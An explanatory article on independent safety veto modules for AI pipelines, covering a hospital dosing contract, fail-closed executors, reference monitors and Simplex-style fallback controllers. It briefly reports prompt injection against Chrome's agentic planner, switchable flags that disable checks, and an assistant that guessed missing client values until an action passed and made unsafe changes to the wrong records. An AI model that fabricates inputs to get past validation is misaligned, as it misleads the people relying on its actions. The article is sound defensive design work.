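# Separate safety veto modules in AI decision pipelines: design, independence and disabled checks

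## What a safety veto module is

A safety veto module is the part of an automated decision system that can stop a decision before it takes effect. A separate component, the specialist model, proposes the decision, such as a dose, a diagnosis, a trade or a robot's next movement. The veto module screens the proposal for danger, and the system acts on it only if the module approves. Nuclear and chemical engineers have kept this kind of check separate from ordinary controls for decades, while designers of AI systems began doing so much later.

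The pipeline has four stages: input, specialist model, veto module and action. In a hospital, for example, the input is a patient's record, and the specialist model uses it to produce a recommendation, such as 5 mg of a drug twice a day. The veto module checks the recommendation, usually along with part of the record, and returns "allow", "block" or "refer to a person". If it returns "allow", the order goes out. Otherwise the system uses a fallback, which is a safe action or state that replaces the proposed one. For a drug order, this may just mean holding the order until a doctor reviews it.

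Several recent systems use a safety veto module. *Medi-Gemma* (2026) describes a clinical assistant in which a language model drafts a response and a rule-based component, the SafetyVerifier, checks it against fixed safety rules before a clinician sees it. In *HazardArena* (2026), an evaluation of robot-control models, a wrapper either passes the robot's action through or replaces it with a command to hold still. The best-known deployed example is probably in Google's Chrome browser, where an AI planner can click and type on a user's behalf. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that approves or vetoes each action the planner proposes. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no raw web content, so hostile text on a page cannot reach it directly. Parker doesn't report how many hijacked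 actions the critic catches, so the post is evidence that such vetoes exist in products but provides little evidence of how well they work.

### A running example

Suppose a hospital's specialist model makes 10,000 dose recommendations, 200 of them hazardous. A separate veto module checks every recommendation. It blocks 180 of the hazardous doses and wrongly blocks 294 of the 9,800 safe ones. These numbers are invented for illustration.

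| | Veto blocks | Veto allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous doses | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Safe doses | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of hazardous proposals that the veto lets through while it is running. At the hospital, this is 20 out of 200, or 10%. A false veto is a block on a safe proposal, and the hospital has 294, or 3% of its safe doses. The veto reduces the hazardous share of recommendations from 2% to about 0.2%, or 20 of the 9,526 that pass.

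The first row of the table looks good, but the first column looks worse, because 294 of the 474 blocks (62%) fall on safe doses. This can happen without any fault in the module. Safe doses outnumber hazardous ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on safe doses produces more blocks than the hazards do. A doctor who suspects that a blocked dose was safe will be right more often than not.

### What a veto is not

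A developer can also train the specialist model itself to decline dangerous requests. The same parameters then produce both the dose and the refusal, so a model that has misread the patient's kidney function will tend to repeat the error when it judges whether the dose is safe. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, argue that rules trained into a model's parameters are hard to inspect and hard to change when norms or risk limits change, and that one narrow failure may force a developer to retrain or withdraw the whole model. A developer can combine trained refusals with a separate veto module. Google trained Chrome's planner against known attacks and then added the critic because, according to Parker, a planner that reads untrusted pages remains inherently vulnerable to instructions hidden in them.

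A veto differs from a majority vote because one objection is enough to block an action. If three models decide a dose by majority, two that miss a drug interaction outvote the one that catches it. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) describes a veto rule for software that manages radio networks. An action goes ahead only if every verifier approves, a single veto rejects it, and any other result, including no votes at all, goes to a person. The paper's experiments use simulated votes, so they test the rule but not the judgement of real verifiers. Letting any verifier block an action also produces more false vetoes. Three verifiers that each wrongly block 3% of safe doses, and err independently, would together block about 8.7% of them.

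An advisory check is weaker than either because it reports a risk but cannot stop the action. For example, it might show a red banner over a dose that the doctor can still order. *Control systems*, guidance on plant control from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives a typical assumption that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, or one time in a hundred at best, after exceptional care over alarms and training. These are planning assumptions about plant operators, not measurements of doctors. But if the hospital replaced its veto with a banner and doctors failed to act on one warning in ten, 18 of the 180 flagged hazardous doses would go ahead, and the number reaching patients would rise from 20 to 38.

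Human review overlaps with a veto, since "refer to a person" is one of the possible verdicts, but the two differ in which actions they cover. Chrome's critic checks every proposed action, while the user confirms only sensitive ones, such as signing in with a saved password, paying or sending a message. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) combines the two in one guard model, which sorts each proposed action into execute, ask or refuse. An operator can move the threshold between execute and ask to change how often the system interrupts someone. This doesn't affect refusals, because the guard refuses whenever "refuse" is the most probable of its three outputs.

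### A contract of its own

"Contract" here means the written specification of what a component takes in, returns and guarantees. The hospital veto's contract might list the drug, dose, units, and the patient's weight and kidney function as inputs, and one of three verdicts with a reason as the output. It might guarantee an answer within two seconds and a miss rate of no more than 10% on an agreed set of test cases.

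In the "interface contract" that Malomgré and Simoens specify, the caller sends the context and the proposed action to a safety check. The check returns a safety score, the uncertainty of that score, a second uncertainty that reflects how thoroughly auditors have covered this kind of case, the thresholds for both uncertainties, and the check's version. A separate enforcement layer then uses these values to make a decision. In their hospital example, a patient reports a possible side effect and asks whether to keep taking a medicine. The second uncertainty is above its threshold because auditors have checked little advice of this kind, so the enforcement layer sends the draft reply for verification instead of releasing it.

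Because the veto has its own contract, a tester can examine it without the specialist model, feeding it a thousand dangerous doses directly instead of waiting for that model to produce them. *ProMedical* (2026) reports a test of this kind on medical answers, measuring recall (the share of real violations that a checker catches) and precision (the share of its objections that are justified). The best checker, a fairly small model, scored 89.09% on F1, which combines the two measures, while an existing medical verifier missed about half the violations. The hospital veto has a recall of 90% but a precision of only 38%. Precision depends heavily on how common violations are in the test set, so a good benchmark figure does not carry over to a ward where 2% of doses are hazardous.

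Because the veto is separate from the specialist model, it can be updated or replaced on its own. Under Malomgré and Simoens's scheme, a newly discovered failure leads to a small signed update of the check, which may contain a local correction or a changed threshold, along with the regression tests that support it. Operators release the update in stages and can roll it back, without changing the specialist model. Any other check that meets the contract could replace the current one. Malomgré and Simoens have shown that the design runs in two scenarios, but they say they do not yet have evidence for every use they have in mind. They also warn that a new version of the specialist model may make kinds of mistakes that the veto's old tests never contained, so they recommend that operators watch for shifts in the verdicts whenever the specialist model changes.

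### Who can overrule it, and what happens when it is silent

A soft veto is a block that an authorised person or component may override, usually with a recorded reason. For example, the hospital veto stops a large dose of morphine, and a pharmacist releases it because the patient has taken opioids for years and tolerates them. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) records the result of such an exception as "waived, not pass", so that nobody later counts the override as a successful check. A hard veto is a block that nobody in the normal workflow can override. For example, an infusion pump may refuse to run above a fixed rate, whatever the nurse keys in.

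Checks also crash, time out and lose their network connection. A system fails closed if it stops the action when the check gives no answer, and fails open if it lets the action through. HSE's guidance gives a mechanical example of failing closed, in which a spring returns a valve's actuator to the safe position when it loses power or air pressure. A shop that accepts card payments while its fraud check is offline has chosen to fail open, which may be reasonable for small sums.

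Failing closed is the safe choice for many drug orders, but not when stopping itself causes harm. A patient who needs insulin, for example, can come to harm because an order sat in a queue behind a crashed server. Industrial standards allow for this. The International Electrotechnical Commission notes in its standard for safety systems in the process industries (IEC, 2003) that some safe states exist only while the process remains under continuous control. US nuclear rules require protection systems to fail into a safe state, or into another state that the designer has shown to be acceptable.

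### From plant shutdown to AI

GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety* reprints those nuclear rules, the General Design Criteria, and dates them to 1971. The idea of a separate veto comes from Criterion 24. As the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criteria for Safety Systems* (1996) summarizes it, protection and control must be separate enough that the protection system still meets all its requirements if any single control component, or any single component the two systems share, fails.

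Chemical plants follow the same principle. Ordinary process control keeps temperature and pressure where production needs them, and a separate protection system takes over when they approach dangerous levels. HSE distinguishes two kinds of protection. A trip detects that the plant has left its safe limits and brings it back or shuts it down. An interlock prevents a control action that might start a hazard, whether the command comes from an operator or from the control system. A veto module is an interlock because it acts on a command before it is carried out. According to the trade magazine Control Global, the IEC standard bars the ordinary control system from carrying out any safety function that needs even the lowest of the four safety integrity levels.

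IEC defines a safety instrumented system as a combination of sensors, a logic solver and final elements such as valves. Software designers who borrow the idea often keep only the logic separate. Most of the AI vetoes described above share their inputs and the means of enforcing their decisions with the rest of the pipeline. The hospital veto reads the same patient record as the specialist model and depends on the ordering software to block an order.

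Learning systems do not fit easily into this tradition. In its guidance, HSE treats their use for direct process control as novel and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks. Research on robots and other learned controllers has since produced several kinds of protective device. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies them in a survey of systems that predict the consequences of their own actions. A shield rejects or replaces an unsafe command. A safety filter changes a command only as much as needed to make it safe. Runtime assurance monitors a learned controller and switches to a trusted backup when conditions go outside set limits, as in the older Simplex architecture. Wang and colleagues stress that runtime assurance needs both the backup and a condition for switching to it, because an alarm alone leaves the unsafe controller running.

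### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several layers of safeguards, so that harm requires more than one of them to fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together cut the risk substantially. In the hospital, the specialist model's training, the veto module and the nurse who reads the label are three layers.

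The most important requirement in the report's definition is that the safeguards be independent. Wang and colleagues write that layers of defence should rest on partly independent observations, models and authority rather than simply duplicate each other, so that one corrupted sensor or faulty learned component does not defeat them all. HSE similarly warns that duplicate control processors of the same design are extremely vulnerable to faults that hit both at once.

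If the hospital ran a second, identical copy of its rule-based veto on the same records, the copy would stop the same 180 hazardous doses and pass the same 20. Similarly, if a clerk enters a child's weight of 44 pounds as 44 kilograms, the specialist model will recommend a dose for a child more than twice as heavy, and the veto module will pass the dose because it uses the same weight field. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and adding more checks on that field would not catch it.

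## Writing the contract between the specialist model and the veto

If the specialist model and the veto read a patient's weight from the same field, an error in that field affects both. A written contract lists every value the veto reads, so a designer can notice the shared input in advance. Several published designs specify such contracts for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by calling other software. Their examples are mostly actions such as sending a message or moving funds, but the contracts would need few changes to cover a drug dose.

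### What the veto receives

The request should carry the proposed action as separate fields rather than as a sentence. "Metformin 1,000 mg twice a day by mouth" becomes a drug code, a number, a unit, a frequency and a route, so the veto can compare numbers without interpreting prose. Each dose also needs one standard form, so that 1 g and 1,000 mg reach the veto as the same dose and trigger the same rules. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents execute, similarly bases its decisions on a "canonical representation" of each action.

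The veto also needs facts about the patient, each with the time of measurement, since a year-old kidney result can mislead more than a missing one. It needs recent orders too, because a veto that checks each order alone cannot catch a cumulative overdose. One gram of paracetamol is an ordinary adult dose, but a fifth gram in the same day exceeds the usual limit of 4 g. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that intercept an agent's actions, requires the policy check to have the accumulated context of earlier actions.

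*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also includes in the request whether the instruction came from the person the agent works for or from content the agent retrieved. A dose that a doctor requested should be handled differently from one that the model copied from a scanned referral letter.

### Which verdicts it may return

The verdict should come from a short, closed list. Faramesh uses permit, defer and deny, allows no probabilistic outcomes, and lets an action execute if and only if the verdict is "permit". *Before the Tool Call* (2026), which describes an authorization step for agents, uses allow, deny and escalate. If the veto returned a score such as 0.7 instead, each program that received it would need a rule for interpreting it, and those rules might differ. A veto can still calculate scores internally, as Malomgré and Simoens's safety check does, as long as something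 converts them into a verdict before the order goes out.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* has five verdicts, two of which split up "refer to a person". "Step up" pauses an action until a human approves it, which might suit an unusually large opioid dose. "Defer" is for cases where the system cannot reach a confident decision, which might happen when a kidney result is missing. The hospital can keep a single "refer" verdict and use the reason code to record which case applies.

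The fifth verdict, "modify", lets the action proceed with changed parameters. For example, the veto could halve a dose and send it on. But nobody has proposed or checked the halved dose, and half a dose of an antibiotic may fail to treat the infection. Faramesh rules out suggesting alternatives at all. The hospital veto may name the rule that a dose broke, but any new dose must be submitted as a new proposal.

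### Reasons, versions and deadlines

A reason code should identify the rule and the value that triggered it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, returns reasons such as `role_not_in_allowlist:member` to the caller and records them. The hospital equivalent might be `KIDNEY_LIMIT:metformin:eGFR=24`. eGFR is a standard estimate of kidney function, and doctors generally avoid metformin when it is below 30.

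*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) shows how a reason code helps. A user of their business software asked an AI assistant to create a client record but gave only a name. With the safety checks on, the assistant received an error listing the missing email address and phone number, and it asked the user for them. With the checks off, it received only "Failed to create client", retried with guessed values, and succeeded on the third attempt. Sohail and Haider count this as a slower success. In a hospital it would be worse than a failure, because a model could guess kidney results until one got the order through. The contract should therefore bar the specialist model from filling in missing clinical values and require them to come from the record or a clinician.

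The version field identifies the rules, thresholds and any model behind the verdict. *Before the Tool Call* requires its check to be deterministic, with no model inference, so the same inputs always produce the same decision. An investigator can then reproduce an old verdict from the saved request and the version. A veto that uses a language model may answer differently the second time, so the log must also keep the original response.

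The log should record every decision, including those that let the action proceed, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* specifies. In the running example, a log of blocks alone would omit the 20 hazardous doses that the veto missed, because they are among the 9,526 it allowed.

The contract also needs a deadline. *Before the Tool Call* requires a decision for every valid request and a denial when the policy is unavailable, but a check that took an hour to respond would meet both requirements. The hospital sets a two-second limit and treats any later response as missing. An "allow" also needs an expiry time, because a new blood test can make a morning decision wrong by the afternoon.

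### The dosing contract in full

Here is the whole contract for the hospital. The figures are illustrative, and the two error rates match the running example.

```
CONTRACT: dose veto, version 3

REQUEST (from the ordering software)
  request_id         unique to this proposal
  patient_id         from the chart the doctor has open;
                     must match exactly one record
  drug               code from the hospital's drug list
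  dose, unit         number above zero; unit from a fixed list
  route, frequency   from fixed lists
  weight_kg          value and time of measurement
  kidney_function    eGFR and time of measurement
  allergies          list, "none known" or "not recorded"
  current_medicines  list, with doses given in the past 24 hours
  origin             clinician's request or retrieved document

RESPONSE (from the veto)
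  request_digest     fingerprint of the whole request
  verdict            allow, block or refer
  reason_code        rule and triggering value
  veto_version       rules, thresholds and any model
  valid_until        time when an "allow" expires

GUARANTEES (veto)
  - answers within 2 seconds
  - misses at most 10% of hazardous doses in the agreed test set
  - blocks at most 3% of safe doses in the same set
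  - never allows a dose with a required field missing
  - never allows a drug that its rules do not cover

DUTIES (ordering software)
  - sends every proposal to the veto
  - has no other route for releasing an order
  - releases an order only on a valid "allow"
  - releases exactly the order that the veto checked
  - records every request and response
```

The guarantee about unfamiliar drugs follows aiAuthZ, which by default denies any tool its policy does not mention. The digest is a short code that the software computes from the request, and it changes if any field changes. This prevents an "allow" for 5 mg from releasing an order that someone has since edited to 50 mg.

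The ordering software is the executor, the component that makes the action happen. Its part of the contract fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
function execute(proposal):
    request  = build_request(proposal)
    response = ask_veto(request, time_limit = 2 seconds)
    record(request, response)

    if response is missing or malformed:
        return hold(request, "NO_VERDICT")
    if response.request_digest != digest(request):
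        return hold(request, "WRONG_REQUEST")
    if response.veto_version not in approved_versions:
        return hold(request, "UNKNOWN_VERSION")
    if now() > response.valid_until:
        return hold(request, "EXPIRED")
    if response.verdict != "allow":
        return hold(request, response.reason_code)
    if not prescriber_may_order(request):
        return hold(request, "NOT_AUTHORISED")

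    send_order(request)
```

Here `hold` stands for whatever fallback the hospital has chosen. The code stops the order on any verdict other than "allow", including a new or misspelled verdict from a later version of the veto. Code that stopped only on "block" would let those orders through.

### The veto can only take permission away

The last test in the pseudocode checks whether the prescriber is authorized to order the drug. An "allow" from the veto means only that the veto found no reason to block the order. It does not authorize a medical student to prescribe morphine, and it does not override a rejection from another check.

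A simple way to implement this is to rank the verdicts by severity, with allow = 0, refer = 1 and block = 2, and take the highest:

$$v_{\text{final}} = \max(v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_n)$$

Under this rule, adding another check can make the outcome stricter but never looser, so a high score elsewhere cannot override a block. The order in which the checks run does not affect the result.

*Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe from the workflow software company Temporal, applies the same principle to content moderation. A language model classifies text as safe, review or block. Fixed rules then check for banned keywords, phone numbers and email addresses, and can only raise the verdict to "block". In one example, the model classifies a promotional message as safe, but a rule blocks it because it contains an email address, and keeps the model's reasoning in the record. Temporal calls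 this an override, but unlike a pharmacist's override of a blocked dose, it stops an action rather than allowing one.

### Why averaging fails

Designers might instead score each proposal on several criteria and act when the average is high enough. Suppose a treatment recommendation scores 9 out of 10 for its fit with the patient's details, 9 for its choice of drug and 2 for safety. The mean is 6.67, so the recommendation clears a pass mark of 6. Even a safety score of 0 would give a mean of exactly 6, which meets the pass mark.

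Giving safety more weight can fix this, but the weight has to be large. If everything else scores a perfect 10, safety needs more than 57% of the total weight before a safety score of 3 pulls the average below 6. With that much weight, minor differences in safety between two acceptable treatments could outweigh everything else about them.

Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, describe a rule that avoids the problem. They studied how language models rate AI-written treatment recommendations for type 2 diabetes. In one version of the rating prompt, the model plays three judges, who score the link to the patient's details ($D$), the therapeutic fit ($F$) and safety ($S$). It then combines them into one result, $R$:

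$$R = \begin{cases} S, & S \le \tau \\ (D + F + S)/3, & S > \tau \end{cases}$$

With a cut-off $\tau$ of 3, scores of 9, 9 and 2 give a result of 2 instead of their mean, 6.67. These numbers are illustrative, since the study scores from 0 to 100. The rule aggregates ratings and does not gate treatment, and the patients in the study were synthetic.

The rule can let a poor safety score raise the overall score. If the safety score is 3 and the other two scores are 1, the mean of all three is 1.67, but the rule returns 3. Returning the smaller of the safety score and the mean would prevent this.

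Baek and colleagues found that the prompt with this rule lowered mean ratings by only 0.11 points out of 100 compared with an ordinary prompt, and the confidence interval included zero. This is weak evidence about whether the rule catches dangerous advice, because a rule that rarely fires would hardly change the average of all ratings.

*DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to question patients and reach a diagnosis. After each turn of the conversation, an automated evaluator scored the model on eight criteria, including safety, accuracy and empathy. If safety fell below a threshold, the reward for that turn was −1, whatever the other scores. If reasoning or accuracy fell below it, the reward was −0.75. Otherwise, the reward was a weighted sum of all eight scores.

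Lai and colleagues then trained a variant with the weighted sum alone. Its safety violation rate, the percentage of responses with a negative safety score, rose from 0.80% to 1.80%, and its score on a benchmark of emergency referrals fell from 54.44 to 52.72. A third variant, trained with no turn-by-turn reward, also had a violation rate of 1.80%, so the weighted sum gave no improvement on this measure.

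The result is only weak evidence for the argument against averaging. If the rate covers the 500 benchmark cases, the difference is about 4 violations against 9, which could easily be chance. The researchers' own evaluator, rather than a panel of doctors, judged what counted as a violation. The veto also acted in the training reward, not at run time, so it made unsafe answers less likely, but nothing in the finished system stops those that remain.

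### Typed contracts in a business application

Sohail and Haider placed a run-time mediation layer, the Bounded Autonomy Layer (BAL), between a language model and an application that manages clients, tasks and invoices. The application's developers write a typed contract for each action. Each contract specifies the inputs, the permission required, a validation function and the function that carries out the action.

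When the model proposes an action, BAL checks the user's permission, looks for missing fields and runs the validation function. It calls the application only after these checks. The application then performs the action through its own services and applies its own controls. BAL has no direct access to the database.

The model's description of valid inputs and BAL's validation rules both come from the application's own schema. This keeps them consistent, but they also share any mistake in the schema. Sohail and Haider found, for example, that a contract for updating clients lacked some default values, which caused five validation failures in a row and blocked legitimate updates. A missing upper limit would instead let bad values through.

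For the experiments, they added flags that turn off some of the layers:

| Check | Which side enforces it | Off flag |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the model only permitted actions | BAL | Yes |
| Validation before execution | BAL, with the application's rules | Yes |
| User confirmation of sensitive workflows | BAL | Yes |
| Restriction to published actions | BAL | No |
| Limits on which customer's and workspace's data an action can reach | Application | No |
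| Authorization and business rules in the backend | Application | No |

Despite its name, the validation flag also skips the second permission check, which runs just before execution. No flag can turn off the limits on customer and workspace data, because the application enforces them on its server and in its storage layer, where BAL's settings have no effect. A builder can likewise put the most important checks where the veto's configuration cannot affect them. For checks that can still be turned off, control over the flags matters as much as the checks themselves.

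Sohail and Haider ran 25 scenarios with GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive model. The full system completed 23 tasks with no unsafe actions. With all three flags set, it completed 17 and made two unsafe changes, both to the wrong client's records. The application's own authorization caught three forbidden actions that BAL would normally have hidden from the model.

The experiment switched all three layers at once, so it measured their combined effect but not what each contributed. It therefore cannot establish Sohail and Haider's hypothesis that disabling each layer increased the failures it targeted without affecting others, though they report it as confirmed. They leave testing one flag at a time to future work.

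They also ran each scenario only once per condition, in one application. They argue that repetition adds nothing for checks enforced by code, which behave the same way every time. This is reasonable for permissions, but not for ambiguous names, where the result depends on the model's output. The full system asked for clarification in three of four ambiguous cases, compared with one of four when the flags were set. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample, zero unsafe actions would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

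The two unsafe changes are the most useful result for a dosing system. In both, the user had permission, the workspace was correct and the data was valid, so the application's checks didn't block the change. A hospital with two patients called John Smith has the same problem, since an order for the wrong man can be valid in every field. Requiring the patient number to match one record doesn't help if the specialist model picked the wrong number. BAL takes the current workspace from the page the user has open, not from the model, and the dosing contract treats `patient_id` the same way.

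## Where the veto sits and what happens after it fires

A veto can only stop actions that pass through it, so its position determines which actions it can miss. When Sohail and Haider switched off the checks in their mediation layer, the application's own authorization still caught three forbidden actions, because every request had to go through the application to reach the data. Position also determines what information the veto has and how much time remains to take a safer action after it fires.

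### Three possible positions

A veto placed before the specialist model receives the patient's record and the request, but the model has not yet produced a dose to check. Its main use is to keep the model away from cases it handles badly. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a presentation on monitoring learned components in aircraft, lists this as the job of an input monitor. For example, if a developer trained the dosing model only on adults, the veto could refuse to pass it a premature baby's record. But the veto cannot catch errors that the model itself introduces, such as a misplaced decimal point in the dose for a patient whose record is complete and ordinary.

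The hospital veto sits between the model's output and the action. It has both the record and the exact dose, so it can compare the dose with the latest kidney result. But it screens only the orders that pass through that point. A drug can still reach a patient unscreened if a doctor types an order by hand, a nightly job renews a repeat prescription or a nurse phones the pharmacy. The dosing contract therefore requires the ordering software to release orders only through the veto.

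The last position for a veto is the device or service that carries out the action. A limit built into an infusion pump applies to every command the pump receives, whether it came from a model, a nurse or a patient. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a pump that lets patients press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, yet the pump as a whole must be safe whatever the patient does. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar design for self-driving cars, in which a run-time monitor, the sensors, low-level control and actuators form a small trusted base for the safety of the whole vehicle.

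The drawback is that a pump may receive a flow rate and a drug name but no kidney result and no list of this morning's tablets. It can block a dose that would be absurd for anyone, but not one that is wrong only for this patient. It also can't check drugs that aren't given through a pump.

A hospital can use all three positions, with a completeness check before the model, the dose veto after it and a fixed cap in the pump. Limits that hold for every patient belong in the pump, because a check there can be bypassed in the fewest ways. Rules that depend on the patient have to run where the patient's record is available.

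### The reference monitor

In computer security, a check that nothing can get around is called a reference monitor. It compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the program's user is authorized to do. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though some of them might be hostile and able to run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the conclusions of an expert panel that based its approach to this problem on the reference monitor.

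Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that implements a reference monitor. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without complete analysis and testing, nobody can know that it works correctly and runs every time.

The check must be invoked every time. If the system suspends it for some group of programs, Anderson writes, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to test. If the hospital exempts its nightly renewal job from the veto because the job only repeats old orders, the job becomes a safety component, and someone has to show that it cannot renew a dose for a patient whose kidneys have failed since the last order.

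Anderson tests a system of the time, the Honeywell 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, against the requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitoring. But programs called the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with this memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system didn't qualify as the monitor either, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. It also wasn't tamper-proof, since several teams had broken into it.

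An AI veto has a harder task than Anderson's monitor, which only has to look up whether a user may read a file. The veto has to judge whether a dose is dangerous, and nobody can test a language model or a large rule base on every possible patient. The practical solution is to separate the judgement from its enforcement. The hospital's `execute` function makes six checks before it sends an order, so a tester can try every combination of pass and fail, at most 64, and confirm that only one releases the order. That small piece of code can plausibly meet Anderson's requirements, but the component that produces the verdict cannot, so the hospital has to estimate that component's miss rate from samples.

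### Simplex: a veto with a second controller

A reference monitor can refuse a request and leave everything as it was, but a moving machine keeps moving after a command is refused, so something has to issue a safe command instead. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed and described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, adds a second controller for this purpose. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral dissertation written under Sha, describes this as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one while gaining the features of the other.

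Sha explains it with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They can still use the fast program if a small verified component lets it only rearrange the items, not add, delete or change them, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program exceeds a time limit or returns a list that is out of order, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the final list is always correct, whatever faults the fast program has.

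Unlike a sorted list, a steering command often cannot be checked for correctness, so Simplex applies a weaker test. It checks whether the simple controller could still recover the system after the command. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the two sets of states on which the rule depends. Admissible states are those that satisfy all safety constraints. Recoverable states are the admissible states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. A car one metre from a wall and driving towards it at 72 km/h is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the car cannot stop in time.

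Let $R$ be the set of recoverable states. In each control cycle, which typically lasts a fraction of a second:

1. The high-performance controller, which may be a neural network that nobody has verified, proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state $\hat{x}$ that the system would reach by the end of the cycle under that command.
3. If $\hat{x}$ lies in $R$, the command goes to the motors.
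4. If it doesn't, the simple verified controller takes over and sends its own command.
5. The simple controller stays in charge until the system has settled, and only then does the decision module hand control back.

In symbols, with $u$ for the command that the system carries out:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{performance}}, & \hat{x} \in R \\ u_{\text{simple}}, & \hat{x} \notin R \end{cases}$$

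The safety argument is an induction. The system starts in $R$, the set of recoverable states. Each accepted command leads to another state in $R$, and the simple controller, by the definition of $R$, keeps the system there. The simple controller can therefore always rescue the system, whatever the high-performance controller proposes. The argument fails if the prediction is wrong, if the engineers drew $R$ too large, or if the simple controller doesn't start in time.

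For the last step, *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a dwell time, a minimum period under the simple controller before control can return. Without it, a system near the edge of $R$ might switch back and forth many times a second. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in safety filters, where small fluctuations near the boundary turn the constraint on and off and wear out the actuators.

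Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had then been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. A secondary controller can also be a single manoeuvre. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground uses a predefined roll and pull.

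Most of the engineering difficulty lies in finding $R$. If it is too large, the system will accept commands it cannot recover from. If it is too small, the simple controller will take over from the high-performance one unnecessarily. To get a larger region without heavy computation during operation, Jäger and colleagues calculated safe regions in advance for different ranges of conditions, and their decision module assembles the one that fits the current situation. They tested the design in two kinds of simulation and on a physical robot that followed a path, where it shielded a controller trained to imitate demonstrations. They report that it stayed safe when they injected faults. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, and even the worst case was under a tenth of the control cycle. Because the worst case is almost 150 times the average, a designer who allowed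 only enough time for the average would miss deadlines.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex's guarantee also holds only if its trusted parts, the simple controller and the decision module, run in every control cycle. An operating-system fault that crashes either one therefore removes the protection. One remedy Sha mentions is to put the simple controller on a dedicated chip that operating-system faults can't reach.

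Little of the proof carries over to medicine, because nobody can compute the exact set of states from which a standard treatment will rescue a patient. A hospital can still use the same structure by keeping a simple, well-understood treatment ready to replace one that the veto blocks, but it has to justify the replacement with clinical evidence.

### Why a late veto is useless

The difference between admissible and recoverable comes down to time. Suppose a car travels at speed $v$, its brakes can slow it at a rate $a$, and a delay $\tau$ passes between the moment the veto fires and the moment the brakes act. The distance it needs to stop is

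$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with braking of 8 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.1 seconds, this is 2 + 25 = 27 metres. If an obstacle is closer than that, the car will hit it:

| Distance to obstacle when the veto fires | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 27 m | 0 km/h |
| 20 m | 38 km/h |
| 10 m | 59 km/h |
| 5 m | 68 km/h |

In all four rows, the veto's verdict that the car must not continue is correct, but in the last row it reduces the crash speed by only 4 km/h. A test that scored the verdicts but ignored their timing would give the veto a perfect score.

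The veto also runs only once per cycle. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the car moves another 2 metres between checks, so the veto has to fire at 29 metres to be sure of stopping. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the general version of this correction, in which the designer shrinks the recoverable region by a margin based on the state's maximum rate of change and the cycle length.

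Stopping distance also depends on road conditions. On a wet road, where braking might reach only 4 metres per second squared, it rises from 27 to 52 metres. A veto with one fixed threshold would have to use 52 metres on dry days too, and would often brake unnecessarily. Jäger and colleagues try to avoid this by fitting the region to the situation.

### Doer and checker in automated driving

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has promoted a related pattern for self-driving vehicles. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) recommends separating the most complex autonomy functions from simpler safety functions, because engineers already know how to certify simple software. A complex "doer" plans and steers, while a simpler "checker" confirms that the doer's commands are safe to execute.

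In the basic doer/checker design, the checker responds to a bad command by shutting down both itself and the doer. Koopman, Wagner and colleagues (2021) note in their patent, *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, that this doesn't work for a system that has to keep operating, such as an aircraft in flight. Their design adds a second doer/checker pair, whose doer continually plans a way to bring the vehicle to safety. A selector uses the normal plan if the first checker approved it, the safety plan if only that one passed, and a preset default if neither did.

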